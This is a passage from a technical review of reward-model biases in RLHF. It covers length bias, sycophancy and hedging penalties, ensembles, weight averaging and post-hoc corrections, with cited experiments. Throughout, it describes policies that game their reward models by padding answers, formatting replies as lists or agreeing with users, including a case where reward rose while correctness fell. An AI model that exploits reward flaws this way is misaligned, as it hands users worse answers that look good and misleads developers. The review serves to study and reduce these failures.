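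The data alone weren't sufficient. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the same 26 million pairs scored 90.3% in the easy setting but 54.8% in the hard one. Even with accurate training labels, a small model that can't detect a factual error relies mostly on style.

The human checks helped most. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, the score rose by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools. People who have looked up a fact probably rely less on how thorough an answer looks.

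The automatic stage keeps a pair without further labelling whenever the reward model agrees with the existing label. If raters chose a long but worse answer and the reward model also favours length, the wrong label passes this check. The second reward model would catch the error only if it didn't share the bias.

### What the rewriting model adds

Reber and colleagues' typo example also points to a problem with how Bharadwaj and colleagues built their training pairs. Their test pairs compare two rewrites, so GPT-4o's incidental changes should mostly cancel out. Their training pairs compare an untouched chosen answer with a rejected answer that GPT-4o has rewritten once. If GPT-4o tidies the prose, the tidier answer is always the rejected one, so the reward model can lower its loss by penalising tidy prose.

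The skew and miscalibration tests would not detect this penalty, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in every test pair. Any such penalty was probably small, since RewardBench scores stayed steady. A simple precaution would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the chosen answer as well, without adding the bias, so that both answers are in its style.

Kim and colleagues may have had a more serious version of the problem. When they correct a preference for a long answer, GPT-4o-mini writes both losing answers, the shortened copy and the degraded copy. A reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's writing instead of better content, which might help explain why theirs scored near 50% on every part of RewardBench. Crome is less exposed because its rewriting model writes winning answers as well as losing ones, and RRM avoids the problem because it rewrites nothing.

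Rewriting can also make the label wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length bias with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise and a longer version that adds examples of suitable exercise, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a reference to the stress hormone cortisol. Some readers would find the longer version more useful. If GPT-4o improved a rejected answer in this way, the rewritten answer might be better than the chosen one, but the training pair would still label it worse.

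*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also adds a bias to the rejected answer, but keeps a pair only if the chosen answer is still better in substance. It searches for biases automatically, using a language model to propose features that a reward model may be rewarding. It then tests each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Only 48% of proposals from the best version, which was trained on the results of such tests, passed both tests.

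*DynaCF* (2026) applies simpler rules when it rewrites chosen answers. It discards a rewrite that shares too few words with the original and, for some kinds of task, one that doesn't preserve the numbers. It shortens a chosen answer only if that answer is substantially longer than the rejected one. These rules can catch a missing number, but they can miss a rewrite that turns a correction into agreement by dropping the word "not", because nearly all the words and numbers stay the same.

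## Ensembles and averaged weights

Even with better training pairs, some of a reward model's errors are due to chance. A second model trained on the same pairs with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, will make some different mistakes. An ensemble combines the scores of several such models, so a policy gains less by exploiting the errors of any one of them. This does not help against a length bias that all the models learned from the same preference data.

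### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ reward models:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{pen}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The last rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with λ setting its strength.

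Suppose four of five models give a poor answer a score of 1, while the fifth has a flaw and gives it 5. All five give a better answer 1.5. The poor answer's mean is 1.8, so it wins under the mean rule. Its minimum is 1 and its penalised score is about 0.5 at λ = 0.5, so the minimum and penalised rules both pick the better answer. But the minimum rule can also reject good answers. If four models give an excellent answer 5 and one mistakenly gives it 1, the minimum rule ranks it below the answer that all five scored 1.5.

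The minimum and the penalty also need the models' scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. If one model's scores for a prompt were all several points below the others', that model would always supply the minimum and the other four would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

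None of the three rules removes an error that all the models share. Suppose five models all add a bonus of 0.002 per token and have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging cuts the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. But 300 tokens of padding add 0.6 to every model's score, so the average and the minimum both rise by 0.6. The disagreement penalty stays the same because all five scores rise by the same amount.

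Averaging even makes padding more likely to determine which answer scores higher. If the random errors are normally distributed and independent between answers, a single model scores a padded answer above an equally good unpadded one 66% of the time. The average of five models does so 83% of the time, because it has less random error to mask the bonus for padding. Real differences in quality also affect the ranking more reliably, so the ensemble can be more accurate overall and still favour padding more consistently.

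The cautious rules help a little if the models agree on the direction of the bias but not its size. Suppose the five bonuses are evenly spaced from 0.001 to 0.003 per token. Ignoring the random errors, the minimum rule halves the reward for 300 tokens of padding, from 0.6 to 0.3. The disagreement penalty at λ = 0.5 subtracts only about 0.02. This penalty grows with the square of the padding length, but adding padding still raises the score until there are about 4,000 tokens of it.

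### Early tests of ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a simulation. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, labeling the training pairs and judging the results. They trained five much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on the same data with different seeds. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

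In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. In the case with wrong labels, taking the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, in which the gold score falls as the policy's reward keeps rising, but taking the minimum or the penalised mean did not.

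Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty weight of 0.01. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Ensembles of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

With wrong labels, disagreement between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% when the reward penalised disagreement. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers that only some of the models overrated, and the penalty seems to have worked by discouraging this.

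This is good evidence that ensembles reduce errors that differ between models, but it is little evidence about length bias. The gold model defined quality, so if it favoured long answers, padding would have counted as an improvement. The wrong labels were also random, whereas raters who are impressed by length err in a consistent direction.

### Different pretraining and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences on two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversations. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which also determined which text they saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members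 didn't.

On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and only 40% if they didn't.

The scores of the winning summaries show why different pretraining helps. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave the winners an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, although all three averages were equal for randomly drawn summaries. Models with the same pretraining therefore repeated about half of the apparent overrating, probably because they kept many of the same internal features and so scored unfamiliar answers in similar ways.

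The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five models with 3 billion parameters each.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best-of-64 | Conversations, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

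The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences and may have shared some of the errors, so the team also used PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't seen this data. PaLM 2's judgments also favoured both kinds of ensemble over single models, but the difference between the two kinds was significant only for summaries. Its judgments showed more overoptimisation after PPO than the larger reward model's scores did, so an evaluator trained on the same preferences can make a policy look better than it is.

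Even with different pretraining, the ensembles kept some errors that all their members shared. The team trained policies with PPO against the mean of five 770-million-parameter models and against each model separately. The same changes appeared with the ensemble as with its members:

- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the chosen summaries in the preference data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
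- In conversations, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its members. In the preference data it was about 8%, for both chosen and rejected replies.
- On the third task, which rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article, summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers.

The news summaries show that the models can also share a preference for short answers. Vague summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong, and every model learned to reward them. The shared preference for lists is harder to explain, because the preference data had no obvious imbalance towards them.

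Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data. Policy training shifts the policy's outputs towards such answers. A reward model that has mostly seen short summaries has to extrapolate when it scores one twice as long, and all the models in the ensemble may extrapolate in the same way.

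### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to run five networks on every answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this cost by averaging the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the full set of weights of reward model $i$. The result is one network, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals.

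Averaging weights works only if the networks started from the same pretrained model. Networks with separate pretraining can store the same feature in different places, so averaging their weights can destroy it. Ramé and colleagues found that when networks shared pretraining, the averaged network's accuracy was at least the average of the individual networks' accuracies. WARM therefore can't use the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Its reward models differ instead in the order of their training data, their training settings, and the stage of the earlier instruction training from which they started.

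On summarisation, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained with a single reward model, by the team's automated preference measure. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, produced better policies and delayed the eventual drop in quality but did not prevent it. The win rate measures overall preference, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Weight averaging probably does not remove a length bias that all the networks share. If the networks' weights are close together, scores change almost linearly between them, so averaging weights gives nearly the same result as averaging scores. The shared 0.6 for 300 tokens would remain. Ramé and colleagues report an advantage over averaging scores when some training labels are wrong. Each network memorises the wrong labels in its own way, and weight averaging keeps mainly what the networks have in common, which would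 include a preference for length that they have all learned.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside one network. They make eight copies, called experts, of some of its internal layers. One expert is always active, and the network learns which of the other seven to use for each token. After training on preference pairs, they merge the experts into one, normally giving the always-active expert 75% of the weight. The merged model took the same time to score as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took about four times as long.

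In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, GPT-4.1 nano preferred answers from the policy trained with the best version on 22.0% of prompts and answers from the policy trained with the mean ensemble on 17.6%, with ties on the rest. A version that used fewer experts per token did worse than the ensemble, winning on 11.8% of prompts and losing on 17.1%. The baseline, an ordinary reward model, picked the preferred answer in only 44.6% of pairs on a helpfulness test, which is worse than guessing.

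Fu and Xue reported that UMM-RM reduced overoptimisation, but the score from a larger reward model still peaked and then fell. They named length as a shortcut that an expert might learn, but did not measure it. Merging can weaken a shortcut that only one expert learned. But all eight experts start as identical copies and train on the same preferences, so they can easily learn the same length bias.

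### What adding more models can achieve

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens as an ensemble grows. Suppose independent training runs produce $n$ reward models, and a policy trains on their mean, $R_n$. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward over all the runs that the training procedure could produce, and let $r^*$ be true quality. If the scores are bounded and β is fixed, then

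$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(R_n)}[r^*] \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\bar r)}[r^*] \quad \text{at a rate of } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\pi(r)$ is the exact solution to the training objective for reward $r$.

If the reward models are right on average, $\bar r$ equals $r^*$, and the policy's quality approaches the best possible at that β. If they share a bias, it approaches the quality of the policy optimized for the biased average. With a shared bonus of 0.002 per token and β = 0.1, 300 tokens of padding multiply an answer's odds by $e^{6}$, or about 400, however many models the developer adds.

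At this rate, using four times as many models halves the bound on the remaining gap. A developer can't use the rate alone to work out how many models are enough, because the bound also contains a constant that can be very large. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant's worst-case value is about 5 billion. The true gap may be far smaller than the bound, but the team ran no experiments with ensembles. The theorem covers only the mean, not the minimum or the disagreement penalty.

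The biases in $\bar r$ depend on what varies between the runs. If only the seed varies, $\bar r$ includes every consistent bias of the dataset and the pretrained model. If the runs also use different pretrained models, some of those biases may average out, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results. Training the runs on preference data from different sources could reduce the shared biases further, but only if the sources have different biases.

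*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly divides the error into a part that all judges share and a part specific to each judge. The shared part changes the ensemble's mean, so a search for high-scoring answers can exploit it, but disagreement among the judges reveals only the part specific to each one.

### Disagreement as a warning in current models

The penalty rule depends on reward models disagreeing more when they are wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) tested how well such uncertainty estimates work with two recent families of open models, Qwen3 and Skywork-Reward-V2, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. Two of the four methods it compared were ensembles. One put 20 small output networks on top of a single frozen language model. The other trained eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adjust a model throughout its layers.

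Each method gives an answer a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. A verdict counts as confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. On RewardBench, no method was best in every setting, and the starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The predicted probabilities were fairly accurate, with an average calibration error usually below 0.10. When a model gave an 80% chance that one answer was better, it was typically right roughly 70% to 90% of the time. But larger models were more often overconfident. As size increased, confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct verdicts rose.

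Even if an ensemble is well calibrated on average, disagreement among its members may not reveal a length bias they share. Suppose two equally good answers would both score 0.7, but padding raises one score to 1.3, and the members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The ranges within two standard deviations are 0.5 to 0.9 and 1.1 to 1.5, which don't overlap, so the ensemble ranks the padded answer higher with high confidence. RewardBench can reveal such a bias only through pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

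In *RewardUQ*, methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when they started from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 than from the general-purpose Qwen3. But every ensemble member then inherits the biases of the same reward model, which may increase the error they share. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so its results don't establish whether the gain in accuracy outweighs this loss of variety.

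*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an ensemble of language models during training to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but training still failed late in the run. The ensemble's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, apparently because the policy had found strategies that worked on all the judges. The decline was easy to see because the problems had known answers, but on open-ended questions a developer would need another way to notice it.

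### Expected effects on length, sycophancy and position

The most direct evidence is on length bias. Summaries doubled in length even with Eisenstein and colleagues' most varied ensemble, so different seeds are unlikely to remove the bias. Combining models with opposite biases might work better, since several newer reward models penalise long answers while older ones often reward them. The bias of the mean is the average of the members' biases, so a bonus of 0.002 per token in one model and a penalty of 0.002 in another would cancel. But if the bonus applies mainly to factual questions and the penalty to essays, both biases would remain at half strength. None of these experiments tested such a combination.

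They did not measure sycophancy either. If raters' choices taught every model to reward agreement, an ensemble will reward it too. Each of the three reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement with a false claim on about 35% of prompts. At least two of the three would favour agreement on 28% of prompts if the models erred independently, and on 35% if they all erred on the same prompts. Combining three models would therefore help only modestly even if their errors were independent, although a larger ensemble could do better.

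Ulusan and colleagues found judges that favoured different slots, so an ensemble that mixed them might cancel part of the position bias. Asking one judge in both orders is simpler, because it needs only two calls and doesn't depend on finding judges with opposite biases, but it doesn't help scalar models with lists of options. Averaging the scores of the four newer models that Fein and colleagues tested would probably preserve the bias, because all four favoured the first option in a sentence.

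## An audit of five reward models, and correction without retraining

Averaging reward models preserves whatever bias they share, and retraining one takes data and computing time. Correcting a finished model takes less of both, and can be done either by editing the activations from which it computes a score or by adjusting the score afterwards. Fein and colleagues tried the first approach after auditing five public reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and their names below give the underlying language model and its size in billions of parameters. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from AllenAI, a research institute. These four score between 69.8% and 89.4% on RewardBench 2. The fifth, a DeBERTa model from 2023, scores 26.4%, barely better than guessing.

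### Right answers at two lengths

Correct solutions to school mathematics problems can be short or long, so these problems are useful for testing length bias. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then wrote a more verbose version of the correct solution, averaging 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with each correct one. A reward model without length bias would choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

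The table shows how often each model did so, before and after the correction that the team later applied.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
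| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the two solutions were about equally long, so its 83.7% on verbose solutions came from length alone. The four newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI's model preferred the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% when it was verbose. The developers of these models had chosen training data to stop them from favouring long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

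Some of the penalty may be deserved, because a small model that triples the length of a solution can add mistakes or clutter. The direction of the bias depends on the task as well as the model. When the team had the newer models score many answers to the same open-ended prompt, the three Skywork models scored longer answers slightly higher.

### Hedged answers

Reward models also tend to penalise expressions of doubt. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that the reward models used for PPO favoured answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Fein and colleagues tested newer models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. They argue that a reward model that can judge the question should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

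Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the knowledge test MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 46.3% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 2.4% of the time. A policy trained against such a model would rarely earn a higher reward by expressing doubt, even when its answer was wrong.

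### Wrong suggestions from the user

When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model got right without the suggestion, the reward model preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the lowest rate and DeBERTa the highest, but AllenAI's much newer model reached 58%.

When the user suggested the correct answer, AllenAI's model agreed 99.6% of the time, more often than when the user was wrong. DeBERTa agreed with correct suggestions 60% of the time, slightly less often than with wrong ones, so whether a suggestion was correct evidently had little effect on whether the model agreed.

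The audit also found that reward models respond to the style of particular language models. The team measured how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with nine others. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that were unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The average absolute correlation across the ten language models was only about 0.1.

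### Removing a direction

The correction uses the activation $h$, the list of numbers from which the reward model's final layer computes its score. Fein and colleagues collect activations for examples with a feature, such as verbose solutions, and for matching examples without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction:

$$p = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}.$$

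To score a new answer, they remove the part of its activation that lies along this direction and pass the rest to the unchanged final layer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Suppose an answer's activation has only two entries, (3, 4), and the final layer weights each by 0.5. The score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If the length direction is (1, 0), the activation has a component of 3 along it. Removing that component leaves (0, 4), and the score falls to 2.0. A second, shorter answer has activation (1, 5). The same correction lowers its score only from 3.0 to 2.5, so it now ranks above the first.

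When the final layer is linear, with weights $w$, the same result comes from changing the weights once:

$$w \cdot h' = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h.$$

In the example, the weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). The new weights are perpendicular to $p$, so the examples with the feature and those without it now have the same average score. This holds only for the examples used to define the direction, and only on average, so an individual answer can still gain or lose from its length.

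The choice of examples is therefore critical. In the mathematics test, both groups contained correct solutions to the same problems, so they differed mainly in verbosity. If the long examples had also been more complete, the correction would have removed the average reward for completeness too. Using a separate output for length can have the same effect.

### How well the correction worked

On the mathematics test, the correction greatly reduced the penalty for verbosity in three of the four newer models, with little change in accuracy on concise solutions. The fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, improved by only 2.1 points. DeBERTa lost its length bias but had no other useful signal for judging solutions, and its accuracy ended near 46% in both comparisons.

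Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had decided to accept a loss of up to five points, which is generous, since the five leading models on the leaderboard are about five points apart. The average also includes DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already too low to fall much. AllenAI's model fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models were essentially unchanged.

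The direction learned from mathematics may not suit other kinds of prompt. On RewardBench 2, applying it raised the correlation between length and the scores of AllenAI's model from 0.37 to 0.44. The team regards this as partly undoing an overcorrection, but it may instead have added a bonus for length on prompts where the model had not penalized length. The correlation pools answers to different prompts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

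For best-of-N, the team built new directions from 293 open-ended AlpacaEval prompts. They drew 64 answers to each prompt and compared the activations of the two longest with those of the two shortest. On 512 other prompts, the average absolute within-prompt correlation between reward and length across the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five, the answers chosen by the corrected model beat those chosen by the uncorrected one on AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate. AllenAI's model did worse after correction, with a win rate of 46.2%.

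The correlation was already weak before the correction, so the gains in quality were small. The longest and shortest answers can also differ in content, which makes these directions less specific to length than the ones from mathematics. With best-of-64 on mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The four newer models changed by at most 0.2 points.

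The correction for hedging had a larger effect. It brought the average accuracy penalty close to zero, and the models became more likely to prefer a hedge when they couldn't identify the correct answer. On MMLU questions that Skywork-Llama-8B got wrong, the rate at which it preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged version fell from 98.6% to 33.7%. On questions it got right, the rate fell from 99.7% to 65.4%. The second drop is a drawback, because the model now prefers an unnecessary hedge about a third of the time.

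Partial removal sometimes works better than full removal. In a related test, the team labeled correct answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured how well each reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question correctly. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half of the component left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged, which suggests that its preference for confidence already contained useful information.

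### Why the correction failed for sycophancy

For sycophancy, the team took the direction between answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and answers that didn't. The table shows the effect of removing this direction, as simple averages over the four test sets. Harmful agreement means favoring an answer that agrees with a wrong suggestion on a question the reward model gets right without the suggestion. Useful agreement means favoring an answer that agrees with a correct suggestion on a question the model would otherwise get wrong. This is a harder test than the one for correct suggestions above.

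| Reward model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Useful, before | Useful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

Every model lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. AllenAI's model lost 54 points of useful agreement, while its harmful agreement fell by less than two points.

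Correcting for sycophancy without losing some useful agreement is hard. Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 to the score of any answer that agrees with the user. On one question, it scores the correct answer 0.6 higher before the bonus, but the user suggests the wrong answer, which the bonus puts ahead by 0.4. On a second question, the wrong answer is 0.6 higher before the bonus, and the user's correct suggestion ends up ahead by 0.4. Removing the bonus corrects the first ranking but makes the second one wrong. Keeping it only where it helps would require a way to tell whether the user is right, and the reward model can't provide that on the second question because its scores without the bonus favor the wrong answer.

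This doesn't explain why so much harmful agreement remained. Fein and colleagues conclude that the activations represent agreement in a way that a single direction can't capture. As further evidence, they report that linear classifiers trained on the activations distinguished verbose from concise solutions with scores of 0.84 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect. The classifiers distinguished harmful from useful agreement with scores of only 0.49 to 0.77.

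However, the two tests aren't equivalent, because the first is about whether an answer is long and the second is about whether agreement is justified. A fairer comparison would test whether the classifier can distinguish useful length from padding, which might also be difficult. The experiment is good evidence that no single direction isolates unjustified agreement, but weaker evidence that length is a fundamentally simpler bias.

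### Subtracting a fitted length curve

Another kind of correction leaves the activations alone and needs only the scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat the reward as the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends on length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a curve $f$ to the rewards and lengths of a large set of answers, and then subtract it:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - f(\ell(y)).$$

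The curve comes from locally weighted regression. For each length, the method fits a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. If answers of 500 characters typically score 1.2 and answers of 1,500 characters typically score 2.0, the correction reduces the longer answer's lead by 0.8 points. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

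Across 33 reward models, subtracting the curve raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.9 points, and applying a plain length penalty before subtracting the curve increased the gain to 3.1. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. But always choosing the shorter answer on RewardBench gives 60% accuracy overall and 90% on difficult chat, and subtracting 1.4 times the curve worked better than subtracting it once. Some of the gain therefore probably came from favouring short answers rather than from removing a bias.

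The results for trained policies are stronger. Huang and colleagues used the corrected rewards to label pairs for direct preference optimisation, with two policies and two reward models. Length-adjusted win rates rose by about 7 to 10 points in all four combinations. In one, a Llama policy's win rate rose from 41.8% to 51.4%, and its average answer shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters.

The method assumes that true quality is, on average, the same at every length. It also fits one curve to answers from all prompts, so differences between prompts can look like a length bias. In the earlier example of two factual answers and two essays, the shorter answer to each prompt already scored higher, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.0054 per word. The longer essay has 200 more words, so subtracting that line increases the shorter essay's lead from 1.0 to about 2.1.

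Fein and colleagues found a similar problem in their best-of-64 test. After Huang and colleagues' correction, the average absolute within-prompt correlation was 0.12, slightly worse than with no correction. However, Fein's team has a competing method, and the later re-test by Lamparth and colleagues isn't fully independent because the two teams share members.

### Holding neurons at their medians

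Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead of one direction. Their method, CIRM, targets five features of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. It has three steps:

1. Over 500 RewardBench examples, measure how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with each feature.
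2. For each feature, select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations.
3. When scoring a new answer, replace each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples.

Two answers then have the same values in those neurons, even if their formatting differs. The rest of the network runs as usual. The team chose how many neurons to edit by testing 100 combinations of settings on the same 500 examples. As a result, they edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, but only 0.085% in FsfairX, which has about 7 billion parameters.

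They compared CIRM to a length penalty and to Huang and colleagues' fitted curve. The table shows accuracy in RM-Bench's easy and hard settings, and the results of training a Llama policy on pairs labelled by each reward model.

| Reward model and correction | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Length-adjusted win rate | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
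| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 44.5% | 1,571 |
| GRM, fitted curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 39.8% | 2,119 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 41.9% | 2,201 |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| FsfairX, fitted curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 43.1% | 1,929 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

The fitted curve reversed FsfairX's bias, making the model more accurate when style favoured the wrong answer than when it favoured the right one. CIRM avoided this, and Shinoda and colleagues present the absence of such trade-offs as its main advantage. But on FsfairX, CIRM avoided the trade-off mostly by changing very little. When labelling training pairs, FsfairX chose the longer answer 63% of the time both with and without CIRM.

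The results for GRM are more encouraging. It scored the longer answer higher in 51.7% of pairs, down from 54.9%, and the Llama policy's win rate rose by more than four points while its answers got no shorter. With a Gemma policy, however, CIRM raised the length-adjusted win rate by only 0.4 points, and the unadjusted win rate and MT-Bench score both fell slightly.

Shinoda and colleagues also found that policies trained with the corrected small reward models did about as well as those trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The correction explains only part of this result. Before any correction, the Llama policy trained with FsfairX already had an unadjusted win rate of 49.7%, compared with 49.6% for the policy trained with the larger model.

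### Editing selected features

The neurons that CIRM selected were mostly in the early layers. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found formatting features in the early layers, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared 500 answers in Markdown with plain-text copies, found the ten features that responded most reliably to formatting, and set them to zero. Across six reward models, average accuracy rose by 7.3 points in RM-Bench's hard setting and fell by 5.1 in the easy one.

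They also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, and overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. This need not contradict Fein and colleagues' results, because the two operations are different. Fein and colleagues remove more from answers that have more of the feature, and they do so just before the final layer. Subtracting the average difference removes the same amount from every answer, including plain ones, at several early layers, so the later layers receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

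A fixed correction also assumes that the developer knows which bias matters. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead selects from edits prepared for seven features, including length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Each edit changes only the weights of the final layer, much as in the two-entry example. For a new dataset, the method favours features that vary most with the reward and edits that change the scores most. This selection doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

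Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points in RM-Bench's hard setting, and by 18.0 and 6.9 points on two other tests of bias. In the hard setting and the test with the 18.0-point gain, style favours the worse response, so a reward model that had learned to penalise style would also improve. Ruling out overcorrection requires a test equivalent to RM-Bench's easy setting, where style and preference agree.

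The team also trained two small policies with GRPO against one of the edited reward models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers less verbose and less sycophantic than those of policies trained on the original reward, and of equal or better quality. Sycophancy scores fell from 0.08 to 0.04 for one policy and from 0.11 to 0.03 for the other. These scores count only sycophantic answers, so they don't measure whether the policies still agreed with users who were right.

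## What happens when a policy is trained on a corrected reward

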